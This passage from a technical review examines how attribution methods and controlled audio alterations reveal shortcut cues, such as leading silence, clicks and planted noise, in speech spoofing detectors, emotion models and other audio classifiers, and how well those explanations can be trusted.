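| Larger network | 10.7% | 36.2% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| Smaller network | 13.4% | 22.6% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| Gaussian mixture | 13.7% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Support vector machine | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Cosine distance | 14.8% | 18.1% | 18.9% | 19.1% |

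Every detector got worse on the ordinary test, and most became harder to fool, although the smaller network's improvement was slight. The click itself affected the original detectors less than the click columns show, because the researchers trimmed each recording before pasting in the click, and trimming alone hurts a detector that relies on the start of the recording.

The 14.6% figure is not a reliable measure of the larger network's error rate with the shortcut removed. Trimming also removes room and equipment noise in the quiet parts of a recording, which is legitimate evidence of a replay. It also leaves everything between the first and last words unchanged, and Chettri, Benetos and Sturm found silence or near-silence there in a few files.

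### Grouping explanations across a dataset

Counting which segment ranked highest worked for ASVspoof 2017 because the cue was always near the start. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, proposed a more general method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), and applied it to image classifiers and game-playing networks. SpRAy computes a relevance map for each input with LRP and groups similar maps. A person then looks at a few examples from each group.

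The grouping uses spectral clustering. In its basic form, a matrix W holds the similarity between every pair of maps, a diagonal matrix D holds each map's total similarity to the others, and the program computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

If the maps fell into k groups with no similarity between groups, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump.

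SpRAy separated the classifier's maps for the horse photographs into four groups, each showing a different strategy. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the watermark, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the watermark. When the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

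The result for aeroplanes is better evidence for this kind of analysis. A neural network recognised them partly by the padding that a program had added to make the images square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but the clusters revealed it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

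Recordings are harder to group in this way because the same cue, such as a click, can occur at a different moment in each file and so produce a different map each time. A person or program has to compare the audio at the peaks to recognize the shared cue.

### Coughs in an emotion dataset

Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues deliberately built a case of this kind, using the random forest from their benchmark with zero-valued masks. They took IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional conversations between actors, and added one of 40 coughs at a random point in every utterance labelled "happy". A network trained on four of the dataset's sessions then classified utterances from the fifth as happy, angry, sad or neutral.

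The area under the curve (AUC) for "happy" rose from 0.761 with the original recordings to 0.943 with the coughs. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen happy utterance higher than a randomly chosen one from the other classes, so 0.5 is chance. A developer who saw only the 0.943 would have thought the model was very good at classifying emotion.

In the plotted example, the importance curve for the network trained with coughs peaks at the cough. Across the test recordings, importance separated segments with a cough from those without one, with an AUC of 0.92.

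For the network trained on the original data, the curve for the same recording peaks at the word "great", with smaller rises at "right", "fully approve" and "wonderful". It also rises somewhat at the cough, although the original data did not link coughs with happiness. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar sound disturbs the scores a little. A developer who saw only this second curve could easily suspect a shortcut that did not exist. Comparing many recordings would help, since a real shortcut should dominate in most of them.

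### Naming the cue automatically

Listening to thousands of highlighted fragments is slow. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, hand most of the work to other models:

1. Explain 30 clips per class with the same kind of random forest.
2. Keep the most important 10% of each clip and set the rest to zero.
3. Have six audio-language models, which take sound and return text, describe what remains.
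4. For each of the six, have a text model reduce the 30 captions to five concepts that recur within the class and do not appear in the other classes.
5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six models produced an equivalent one.

They tested the procedure on ten datasets from AudioSet, a large collection of clips whose sounds people have labelled. The labels used here include start and end times. Each dataset has five classes (applause, dog, bird, car and liquid) with 500 clips per class. For each class there is a clean version and a version in which every clip of that class also contains a second sound, such as laughter with applause. The other four classes are identical in both versions.

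They tested each classifier that had been trained on correlated data on clips with and without the second sound, to see which of these correlations the classifiers had learned as shortcuts. Each score is the average of the recall for the target class and the recall for everything else.

| Class and added sound | With the sound | Without it | Concepts found in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | Laughter, applause |
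| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | Speaking, water splashing |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The fall was statistically significant for the first four pairs. The procedure clearly named three of those four shortcuts but described the other, wind, only as "continuous sound". One of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified wind, but the vote discarded its answer because no other model gave the same one.

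The dog and clock pair is informative because the classifier had not learned that correlation and no clock appeared among the concepts, whereas captions of the full clips might well have mentioned one. This suggests that the attributions add something to a plain description of the data. However, this is a single pair, and the researchers do not report what the captioning models would have found without the attributions.

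For the clean applause classifier, the method also produced the concepts "crowd noise", "explosion" and "beep", which nobody had planted. The researchers attribute "explosion" to the captioning models mislabelling dense clapping, and trace "beep" to music that the masking had cut short. As for "crowd noise", 21 of the 30 applause clips had crowd-related labels. The researchers present such concepts as a strength of the method, because it can reveal shortcuts they did not plant. But they did not remove the crowd noise to test whether the classifier relied on it, and crowds and applause also occur together outside the dataset.

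Votes do not distinguish the real shortcuts from the rest either. "Beep" received four of six votes, and "continuous sound" received three. A developer who did not already know about the wind would have needed to listen to the clips for both.

### Phonemes and pauses in ASVspoof 5

The latest work on spoofing detectors applies the same idea of a dataset-level pattern to units of speech. Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, studied a convolutional classifier trained on ASVspoof 5, a newer dataset in the series. They used Grad-CAM, which works on the activations of a late layer. With Aₖ(t) as the activation of channel k at time t, the importance of that moment is

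M(t) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(t))

where αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to channel k, averaged over time. Taylor and colleagues computed one curve for "bona fide" and one for "spoof", then used transcription and alignment software to match the curves to phonemes. They also scored pauses, which the word-level explanations of Pastor and colleagues left out.

The importance of several phonemes, including /l/, /s/ and /z/, differed significantly between attacks, and the type of attack was strongly associated with the kind of sound that dominated (p < 10⁻⁹). The importance of pauses also differed, notably between synthetic speech and converted voices. The speaker also mattered. A pooled EER hides such variation. The EER was below 4% for some combinations of attack and speaker and above 20% or even 40% for others.

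These patterns give a developer something specific to test, but they do not expose a shortcut. Speech synthesisers may produce odd pauses, in which case a detector is right to use them. Taylor and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM shows saliency and not causes, and that the detector may be responding to a highlighted phoneme's duration or pitch instead of the phoneme itself. Other attributions have pointed to cues that look legitimate. *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* mentions an earlier study that rebuilt audio from the regions Grad-CAM had highlighted. Listening to the rebuilt audio suggested that the detector used the buzziness and rhythm of the speech.

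### When nobody knew the answer

In the planted cases, the experimenters already knew what they were looking for. Anyone who has just added coughs to a dataset will recognise a peak over a cough, and only someone who knows about the wind would count "continuous sound" as a partial success. These experiments show that an explainer can locate a strong, brief cue, but they are weak evidence that a developer who didn't know about the cue would have worked out what was wrong.

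The zeros in version 1.0 counter the objection, because Chettri and Sturm set out to learn what their detectors used without a particular cue in mind. The watermark and the aeroplane padding also counter it, though those cases involve images. The SLIME study is an intermediate case. The team already knew that the openings of the version 1.0 files had been faulty, so finding trouble at the start of a recording was not surprising. But they had not expected so many spoofed files to begin with speech or a tone, and this prompted a wider search that turned up the clicks.

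In speech, the clearest unplanned discoveries come from one dataset and largely one group of researchers, who do not say how many other highlighted segments revealed no fault. The same group also found a fault without using attributions. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) noticed that a network did much better on the last four seconds of the ASVspoof 2019 replay recordings than on the first four. They inspected the files and found silence at the end.

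## The case for altering the audio and watching the score

Chettri, Stoller and colleagues found out whether the silence mattered without needing an attribution. They trained their models on the original recordings, removed the silence only from the test recordings and compared the error rates. The EER of their convolutional network rose by 13.82 percentage points.

Researchers who favour interventions argue that an experiment like this answers the developer's question directly. The developer changes one named property of the recordings, leaves the rest alone, and measures how the scores change. An attribution, by contrast, is an estimate that depends on the baseline, the mask and the surrogate. Occlusion and LIME also alter the audio, but they mask arbitrary pieces of a single recording, and a person still has to work out what those pieces contained.

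Interventions can also test for cues that attributions handle badly. One is compression, which affects a whole recording. Another is the delay before speech in ASVspoof 2017, which SLIME largely missed.

### How far silence alone goes

The best-known example comes from the part of ASVspoof 2019 that covers synthetic and converted speech. Its training and development sets contain six types of attack. Its evaluation set contains thirteen, only two of which use algorithms from the training data.

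In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller and colleagues measured the silence at both ends of these recordings and found much more in the genuine ones than in many of the attacks. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually trim the silence from their training recordings, because silences of arbitrary length make training harder. The systems therefore produce speech with hardly any silence around it. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports that the median leading silence in the evaluation set is 0.77 seconds for genuine files and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

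Müller and colleagues then trained a small network on only one number per file, the duration of the leading silence. Its EER was 15.12% on the evaluation set and 31.09% on the development set, where fewer of the attacks have a telltale duration. This kind of test takes little compute, and researchers can also run it on patients' recordings, but it measures the dataset rather than any particular detector.

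Three networks were trained on differently prepared recordings to test whether real detectors used the silence. The table gives their equal error rates (EERs) on the evaluation set.

| Network | Full recordings | Random 2.4-second excerpts | Silence trimmed from both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 5.87% | 24.68% | 27.23% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.48% | 20.02% | 26.27% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 8.33% | 19.05% | 27.28% |

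Without reliable access to the silence, all three did worse than the network that used only the silence's duration. They could still recognise attacks of the kinds in the training set. The second network's EER after trimming was only 0.68% on the development set, which has the same attacks. The silence had probably helped with the new attacks, since different synthesis systems all tend to start the speech promptly.

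These figures describe retrained networks, which could have learned to use other cues. To measure how much an existing network depends on silence, one has to trim only the test recordings. When Müller and colleagues did this with an LSTM, its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. They also gave their networks the duration as an extra input, but this brought no improvement, presumably because the networks were already extracting it from the audio.

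Trimming silence removes both its duration and its content. As with replayed speech, the content may be fair evidence, because a synthesiser is unlikely to imitate background and microphone noise perfectly. Müller and colleagues therefore object only to the uneven durations. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) separates the effects of duration and content by masking either the silence or everything else. The proportion of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, and the content of the silence mattered for detecting converted voices.

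### A control for the damage done by trimming

If a detector does worse on trimmed recordings, trimming may simply have damaged them. Elabid and Arar checked for this by training and testing in all four combinations. They used WavLM Base, a speech network that its developers had trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings. They kept its weights fixed and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. For layer 4, the EERs on the evaluation set were as follows:

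| | Tested on full recordings | Tested on trimmed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on full recordings | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained on trimmed recordings | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming the test recordings lowered the score of the classifier in the top row by 6.27 points and that of the one in the bottom row by only 0.62. Any damage that trimming did to the speech should have lowered both scores, so the difference between the two drops, 5.65 points, is a better measure of reliance on silence than 6.27 alone. The classifier in the bottom row was trained only on trimmed recordings but did slightly better on full ones, so unfamiliar audio does not always lower the score.

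Trimming only the test recordings raised the EER of classifiers trained on full recordings at every layer, by between 6.3 points (layer 4) and 19.9 points (layer 1). A researcher who ranks layers by how much they reveal about spoofing is therefore partly ranking them by how much they depend on silence.

Elabid and Arar also trained a silence-only classifier on ASVspoof 2019 and ran it on In-the-Wild, an independent collection of recordings of public figures. Its EER was between 49% and 58%, depending on the features and the definition of silence, compared with 19% to 23% on the ASVspoof evaluation set. The fakes in In-the-Wild have more leading silence than the genuine recordings, so the rule learned from ASVspoof performs at about chance or worse there.

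### Planting a cue on purpose

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, went beyond the cues that were already in the data. They took ASVspoof 2019 and added a cue of their own to one class, using one of five alterations:

- MP3 compression at a random rate between 16 and 256 kilobits per second, after which they decoded the file again
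- white noise at a random signal-to-noise ratio between 0 and 30 decibels
- loudness normalisation, which multiplies the whole recording by a constant to reach a randomly chosen level
- non-speech blanking, which replaces a proportion of the non-speech frames with zeros
- µ-law coding, a telephone format that rounds the samples to a small number of levels.

They altered the audio of one class in the training data, then altered either the same class or the other one in the test data. The number of files, the labels and the training settings stayed the same. If a detector has learned to use the alteration, its error rate should fall when the same class is altered in the test data and rise when the other class is.

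Sahidullah and colleagues extended the scheme with conditions in which both classes get the same treatment. The table gives their EERs for AASIST, a neural network that works directly on the waveform. They trained it with RawBoost, an augmentation method that randomly distorts the training audio.

| Files altered | Noise | MP3 | Loudness | Blanking | µ-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed, in training and test | 0.01% | 0.52% | 1.32% | 0.56% | 1.62% |
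| Genuine, in training and test | 0.22% | 0.88% | 2.20% | 1.33% | 1.98% |
| Genuine in training, spoofed in test | 99.82% | 35.96% | 7.79% | 1.90% | 2.26% |
| Spoofed in training, genuine in test | 99.95% | 36.03% | 9.88% | 27.06% | 1.64% |
| All files | 4.05% | 3.12% | 2.98% | 1.62% | 1.88% |
| All test files, no training files | 14.71% | 3.71% | 2.31% | 1.62% | 1.78% |

Noise gives the clearest result. The detector is almost perfect when the association is intact, but reversing it raises the EER above 99%, which means that nearly every fake scores higher than nearly every genuine recording. When every file contains noise, the EER is only about 4%, so noise alone does not explain the failure. The last row shows a pure domain shift, in which noise appears only after training and affects both classes equally. This raises the EER to 14.71%, far less than reversing the association does. The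 development and evaluation EERs on ASVspoof 2017 could not distinguish reliance on the association from domain shift.

Loudness matters much less, though not for every detector. AASIST's EER stays below 10% even when the association is reversed, and the EER of a Gaussian mixture model stays between 7.6% and 9.0% in all four one-class conditions. This is probably because ordinary recordings already vary in loudness, so a random level is a poor marker of the class. But the EER of a convolutional network that Shim and colleagues tested rose from at most 1.6% with the association intact to more than 20% with it reversed.

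The effect of µ-law coding also depends on the detector. It hardly affects AASIST, but for the Gaussian mixture model the EER is about 0.4% when the association holds and about 80% when it doesn't. A developer therefore can't apply one detector's list of dangerous cues to another. Random distortion during training did not protect AASIST from the noise, because the noise still marked one class.

The effect of blanking depends on which class was altered in training. Reversing the association raises AASIST's EER to 27% if the spoofed training files were altered, but only to 1.9% if the genuine ones were. *Beyond Silence* (2024), which combines these alterations with silence trimming, suggests a cause. The loss (the error that training minimises) is much larger for the spoofed class, so training concentrates on that class and the network presumably learns its marks more thoroughly.

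### Modelling the scores

An error rate doesn't show how far the scores moved. Shim and colleagues, and later Sahidullah and colleagues, therefore fit a linear mixed-effects model to the score of each test file:

s = μ + d × y + β·u + b + ε

Here y is 1 for a genuine recording and 0 for a fake, so μ is the average score of a fake and d is how much higher genuine recordings score on average. The vector u describes the suspected influence, and β gives its effect on the score. The random effect b allows each group of files, such as those from one speaker, to have its own typical score, and ε is whatever remains.

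For the planted cues, u has two entries. One is 1 if the test file was treated differently from the genuine training files, and the other is 1 if it was treated differently from the spoofed ones. The two fitted coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a single number β describes them. The gap between the average scores of genuine and spoofed files is d for the original data, d + 2β when the association holds and d − 2β when it is reversed.

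For noise and a light version of AASIST, d is 0.50 and β is 0.60 on standardised scores. The gap is therefore 1.70 with the association intact and −0.70 with it reversed, so the noise affects the score more than the voice does. For loudness, d is 0.625 and β is 0.008, and the two gaps are nearly the same (0.64 and 0.61). The model describes the scores only roughly, though, and leaves 69% of their variance unexplained in the noise case.

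### Predicting the label from an unwanted feature

The same regression works on unaltered recordings if u contains a measured property. Sahidullah and colleagues measured two that a spoofing detector should preferably ignore: the proportion of non-speech and the signal-to-noise ratio. For each one, they built a nuisance classifier, which tries to predict the label from that property alone. If w is the measured value, the classifier's score is

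ℓ = log [p(w | genuine) / p(w | spoofed)]

They estimated the two probability densities from the training files. A database designer wants this classifier to do no better than chance, which is an EER of 50%. Its EER was 34.14% with the signal-to-noise ratio and 20.45% with the non-speech proportion, so both properties help predict the label, and the non-speech proportion predicts it better.

They then used ℓ as the predictor in the regression, with random effects for speaker and attack type. The coefficients show how the main detector's score changes when ℓ rises by one unit, meaning the property looks more typical of a genuine file.

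| Detector and class of file | Non-speech proportion | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST, genuine | 3.89 | −0.18 |
| AASIST, spoofed | −1.49 | −0.07 |
| Gaussian mixture, genuine | 3.78 | −0.38 |
| Gaussian mixture, spoofed | −2.67 | 0.07 |

The raw coefficients exaggerate the contrast, because one unit of ℓ is a much bigger step for non-speech than for noise. Within a class, ℓ has a standard deviation of about 0.40 for the non-speech proportion and 1.32 for the signal-to-noise ratio. A change of one standard deviation therefore moves AASIST's score for a genuine file by about 1.6 for non-speech and 0.24 for noise. Non-speech still has six to seven times the influence of noise, but the raw coefficients put it at more than twenty times.

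The negative coefficients for the spoofed files are puzzling. If a detector simply treated more non-speech as evidence that a recording is genuine, fakes with more of it should also score higher, but they score lower. The regression gives each type of attack its own baseline, so it compares fakes mainly with others from the same synthesiser, which may account for the negative sign. Sahidullah and colleagues do not discuss it. These results are also correlations. Recordings with more non-speech may differ in other ways that affect the detector's score, so testing whether the non-speech itself matters would require changing it.

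### Speaker verification and the choice of pairs

Sahidullah and colleagues also applied the regression to speaker verification, where the shortcut can come from how researchers select test pairs. A verification network turns each recording into a vector, and the score is the similarity between two vectors, which should be high when both recordings come from the same speaker. If those two recordings also come from the same session, a system could do well on the test by comparing rooms and microphones. If the pairs from different speakers always combine a man and a woman, the system could reject them by gender alone.

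They used VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity voices from YouTube videos. They kept the network the same and changed only the choice of pairs. The table gives the EERs.

| Pairs of different speakers | Same-speaker pairs from one recording | Same-speaker pairs from different recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Different gender and country | 0.11% | 0.69% |
| Different gender, same country | 0.13% | 0.83% |
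| Same gender, different country | 0.24% | 1.59% |
| Same gender and country | 0.39% | 2.63% |

The highest EER is 24 times the lowest. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A bank may not care whether its system rejected an impostor because of the voice or because of an unfamiliar phone. Sahidullah and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who wants to know how well a network compares voices should choose the hardest pairs, since helpful differences, such as an unfamiliar phone, may be missing elsewhere.

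In the regression, a shared speaker adds 0.534 to the similarity and a shared recording adds another 0.171, while a shared country adds only 0.011 and a shared gender 0.009. These coefficients understate the effect of gender on the EER. With same-speaker pairs from different recordings, matching the gender raises the EER from 0.69% to 1.59%, while matching the country raises it only to 0.83%. This is probably because the regression describes average scores, whereas the EER depends on the few pairs of different speakers that sound most alike.

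This part of the study has no interventions because it was not feasible to change a speaker's gender or country, or the session a recording came from. This makes the effect of a shared recording hard to interpret. Two excerpts from one interview share a microphone and a room, but they also share the speaker's mood and health, which affect the voice itself.

### A detector with a silence-only component

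Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, present a detector that can be tested for shortcuts by adding or removing part of it. It has five small networks ("experts"), each of which detects one known fault of synthetic speech, such as jumps in pitch or an over-smoothed spectrum. They train each expert on genuine recordings and on copies with that fault imitated, so the fault is the only difference between the two classes. Each expert returns a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if its evidence points to "fake", and the system adds up the five values.

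The five experts had an EER of 19.76% on the text-to-speech attacks in ASVspoof 2019. Adding a sixth expert that receives only statistics about silence durations lowered the EER to about 12%. For an attack that combines two synthesis networks, Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN, the silence expert's average ratio was 2.27, while none of the other five exceeded 0.06. This fits the trimming results of Elabid and Arar, in which the same attack's EER rose by 17 to 24 points, more than any other attack's.

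A fall in the EER doesn't prove that the new expert uses a shortcut, because an expert that detects a real synthesis fault would lower it too. Negroni and colleagues can call it a shortcut because they know what the expert receives and where the difference in silence comes from. Their design lets them see how much silence contributes to each decision and remove that contribution without retraining the rest of the model. With an ordinary network, they would have to trim the recordings and couldn't be sure that trimming changed nothing else.

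### Where interventions go wrong

Altering the audio can only test for a cue that someone already suspects. Sahidullah and colleagues acknowledge using their knowledge of speech to choose the alterations, and they expect that a fully automatic search for shortcuts would need additional, stronger assumptions. None of their five alterations would have singled out the click at the start of genuine files in ASVspoof 2017. They also tested one alteration at a time, but real recordings often differ in microphone, echo and compression at once.

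Even a simple alteration may change too little or too much. Elabid and Arar removed sound at either end of a file if it was more than 40 decibels below the loudest part. A brief noise before a pause could stop the trimming early and leave some silence behind. A classifier that used only this silence still had an EER of 33% to 36%. With a stricter limit of 15 decibels, they removed a median of 54% of each genuine evaluation file, possibly including quiet speech.

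Shorter files can cause another problem, because many programs pad them with zeros to a fixed length. In WavLM Base, padding changes the features of the whole recording, including the part that contains speech. Elabid and Arar avoided padding for this reason, while Rubio and colleagues, whom they cite, included it among their manipulations.

Altered audio can also be unlike anything in the model's training data. When Chettri, Stoller and colleagues trained their models without silence and tested them on recordings that contained it, the convolutional network performed well, but the error rates of two Gaussian mixture models rose dramatically. Losing a shortcut based on silence can't explain the rise, because these models were trained without silence. The researchers suggest that both the genuine and the spoofed model gave the silent frames a low likelihood because neither had been trained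 on any, so those frames contributed little to the decision.

Planted cues have a different weakness. The 99% error rate shows that AASIST can learn to rely on noise if noise marks one class perfectly, but it doesn't show that a detector trained on the original dataset does so. To test that, Sahidullah and colleagues also left the training data unchanged and altered one class in the test data only. AASIST's EER was 1.06% when they added noise to the fakes and 13.27% when they added it to the genuine recordings. With MP3 compression instead of noise, the Gaussian mixture model's EER was 4.01% and 61.26%, respectively.

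Both detectors therefore tend to misclassify degraded genuine speech as fake. They may have learned from the original data to associate noise and compression with spoofing, or the alterations may have masked the cues they use to recognise genuine speech.

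## Whether attributions report what a speech model uses

An attribution can suggest a cue to test only if it highlights parts of the recording that the model uses. Shen and colleagues divide this requirement into reliability and validity, terms from psychological testing. A method is reliable if repeating the measurement under similar conditions gives the same result, and valid, or faithful, if that result is correct. For example, a method that always highlighted the first tenth of a second would be perfectly reliable, but its results would usually be wrong.

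### Nine copies of one model

Shen and colleagues measured reliability by fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each task and comparing the explanations. They changed only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. The model identified the speaker in one task and the speaker's gender in another, both using 12,040 utterances by 40 people. In the third, it identified the action, object and location in a spoken command. Accuracy was between 99.0% and 99.9%.

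They explained each model's outputs with four methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion. For every pair of models, they then calculated the inter-seed agreement (ISA):

ISA = (1/N) × Σ |top(Aᵢ) ∩ top(Aⱼ)| / |top(Aᵢ)|

Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the attributions for the same recording from models i and j, and "top" selects the 20% of positions with the highest scores. The sum runs over the N test recordings. For example, a four-second recording has 200 frames of 20 milliseconds, so its top 20% contains 40 frames. Two random rankings would have 8 of their top 40 frames in common on average, so chance agreement is 20%.

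Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement did not exceed 50% for most tasks. Its agreement was highest on gender, with a median of about 70% when the researchers scored the output of the network's first block, though the figure varied widely between pairs of models. LIME's agreement was barely above chance in most cases. Averaging the scores within each word helped little, and agreement on the commands stayed below 60%.

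Masking whole words worked much better, but only for the commands. "Turn up the bedroom heat" has five words, so the top 20% is one word, and two models agree if the same word ranks highest for both. Agreement was lower for the location than for the action and object, perhaps because commands contain several words that hint at the location. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable. Masking whole words also gives no score to the gaps between them, as in the explanations of Pastor and colleagues.

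### What disagreement between seeds means

Low agreement counts against an explanation method only if the nine models use the same parts of each recording. Shen and colleagues assume they do, because the models start from the same pre-trained network and reach nearly the same accuracy. However, almost any stretch of speech contains evidence of who is talking, so one model could correctly identify the speaker from the first few vowels and another from the last few. Shen and colleagues suggest that such redundant cues explain the poor results for gender and speaker identity.

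Fleiss' κ measures how similarly the models behaved, from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for complete agreement. On the full test sets κ was at least 0.98, but models that are right 99% of the time will almost always agree, whatever cues they use. On the recordings that at least one model got wrong, κ was 0.36 for gender, 0.68 for speaker identity and between 0.52 and 0.60 for the commands. The gender figure depends on very few recordings, since each model made two or three errors in about 2,400.

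Agreement between two models' attributions can be low even if the models use the evidence in the same way. If every frame of a voice matters about equally, tiny differences determine which frames reach the top 20%.

Some of the disagreement may still come from the explanation method. LIME draws its masks at random and, with 10-millisecond segments, has to score 400 of them in a four-second recording, so two runs on the same model might also disagree. Shen and colleagues do not report comparing such runs, which would have shown how much of the disagreement came from sampling. Gradients and Integrated Gradients have no such randomness, so their disagreements must come from differences between the trained models, though those differences may have little effect on the output.

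Whatever the cause, a developer who retrains a model can't assume that the old explanations still apply.

### Tasks where the answer has a known place

Testing whether an attribution is correct requires knowing what the model uses. Bolaños and colleagues therefore chose tasks where the evidence occurs at a known time. Their models detect the word "little", detect speech, music or dogs, or count the kick-drum hits in a sequence of ten drum sounds. A good explanation should give the 100-millisecond segments inside these events higher scores than the segments outside them. They measured this with the AUC, averaged over recordings.

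The linear surrogates did worse than the random forest but still far better than chance. For the word "little", every method had an AUC of almost 1.0. This is good evidence that the model relied on the word, as the test assumes, and that the explanations pointed to the right moments. Otherwise, the scores would not have matched the timing of the word so closely.

The AUCs for the other tasks were lower, partly because the marked events include sound the model may not need. A drum hit starts loud and then fades. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first 0.25 seconds of each kick, the best method's AUC rose to nearly 1.0, and the ranking of the methods did not change.

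These results come from 44 to 71 recordings per task, all containing the event. The researchers explained only correct detections and counts, because a model that makes a mistake may have used something outside the event. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the methods explain errors, which are often what a developer wants to investigate.

### Scores that need no known answer

Nobody can mark the exact moments at which a voice reveals sadness or a disease, so researchers often measure faithfulness without a known answer. A common score is

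FF = f(x) − f(x without the top X% of segments)

A large fall in the output suggests that the explanation identified segments that mattered. Sarpong and Commey describe several such measures and warn that they are not equivalent. For example, one can keep only the top segments and measure how much of the output remains. *Listening with Attention* (2026), a study of transcription models, adds the top frames back to a masked recording and tracks how quickly the transcript recovers. It presents the resulting curves as proxy evidence rather than proof.

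Bolaños and colleagues compared FF with their known event times for values of X from 1 to 50. The two measures gave very different results at every value. On the drum task, SHAP scored best on FF and worst against the event times.

One possible reason is that masked audio is unlike the training data. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* that an image model's output may change a lot on such inputs even if the removed part was unimportant. SHAP attributions are also based on which masks lower the score, so a test that masks segments again may favour SHAP. SHAP could correctly describe how the model responds to masks, but a developer needs to know how the model responds to real recordings.

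The event times could also be wrong, because they are based on the assumption that the counting model uses only the kicks. It might also use the other drums.

### Suppressor variables

Bolaños and colleagues, citing work by Haufe, Wilming and others, also warn that faithfulness scores can reward explanations that highlight suppressor variables. A suppressor variable has no association with the label but helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

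Suppose a spoofing detector takes two measurements from each recording, one from the speech and one from a pause. Let y be 1 for genuine recordings and −1 for fakes, and let n be the background noise relative to the average, which is unrelated to y. The measurements and the detector's output are

speech = y + n, pause = n, output = speech − pause = y

The detector is always right because it subtracts the noise. For a genuine recording that is quieter than average, with n = −3, the speech measurement is −2 and the pause measurement is −3. Gradient times input gives the speech a score of −2 and the pause 3. Replacing the pause measurement with the average, 0, lowers the output from 1 to −2 and changes the verdict to "fake". Replacing the speech measurement with 0 raises the output to 3. Both the attribution and the faithfulness score therefore identify the pause as the main evidence that the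 recording is genuine.

This attribution is faithful, since the detector does use the pause. But a developer could wrongly conclude that the pauses in this dataset predict the label, and look for a fault in the data. The developer can check this by training a classifier on the pauses alone, like the nuisance classifiers of Sahidullah and colleagues. If the pause is only a suppressor, the classifier's EER will be about 50%.

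### Locating phonemes

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) tested LIME on a phoneme recogniser. They used TIMIT, a set of read sentences in which linguists marked where each phoneme starts and ends. For one sentence from each of 630 speakers, they masked random segments and noted whether a given phoneme stayed in the output. They then checked how highly LIME ranked the segment where that phoneme occurred.

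| Method | Correct segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0–3% | 6–12% | 13–16% |
| LIME with masks anywhere in the recording | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| LIME with masks limited to a short window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Same, with equal segments of 70 milliseconds | 86% | 96% | 97% |

Limiting the masks to a window helps because distant sounds rarely affect a phoneme, so masking them mostly adds noise. The last row is harder to compare with the others because nearly 40% of the phonemes overlap more than one 70-millisecond segment, and a high rank for any of those segments counts as a success. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes high scores easier to get.

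The window also limits what LIME can find. If a recording has the same cue at both ends, a short window never masks both, so the model can always use the other one. The method suits phonemes because the evidence for a phoneme is close to it in the recording. Wu and colleagues expect full transcription to be harder to test, since a language model can supply a word from context, in which case no single stretch of audio is the correct answer.

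They also used the explanations to compare the recogniser's errors on women's and men's speech. The recogniser often replaced the vowel "er" with "uw" at two places in the sentence. The most frequently highlighted segments were near the first place for women and mostly near the second for men. On inspection, 64% of these errors in women's speech were at the first place, compared with 47% in men's. Knowing this could help with further training, but comparing the transcripts would have revealed the same pattern without explanations.

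### Tests on image models

Consistent attributions can also come from a method that hardly depends on the model. The standard tests for this come from research on images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and compares the attributions from before and after. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it changes when the weights do. Another test compares the attributions with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

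Some methods produce attributions that do not depend on what the model has learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, gives the example of guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, found the same weakness in several related methods, including a version of LRP. Replacing the upper layers' weights barely changed these methods' attributions.

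*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the data. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the test on specially made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

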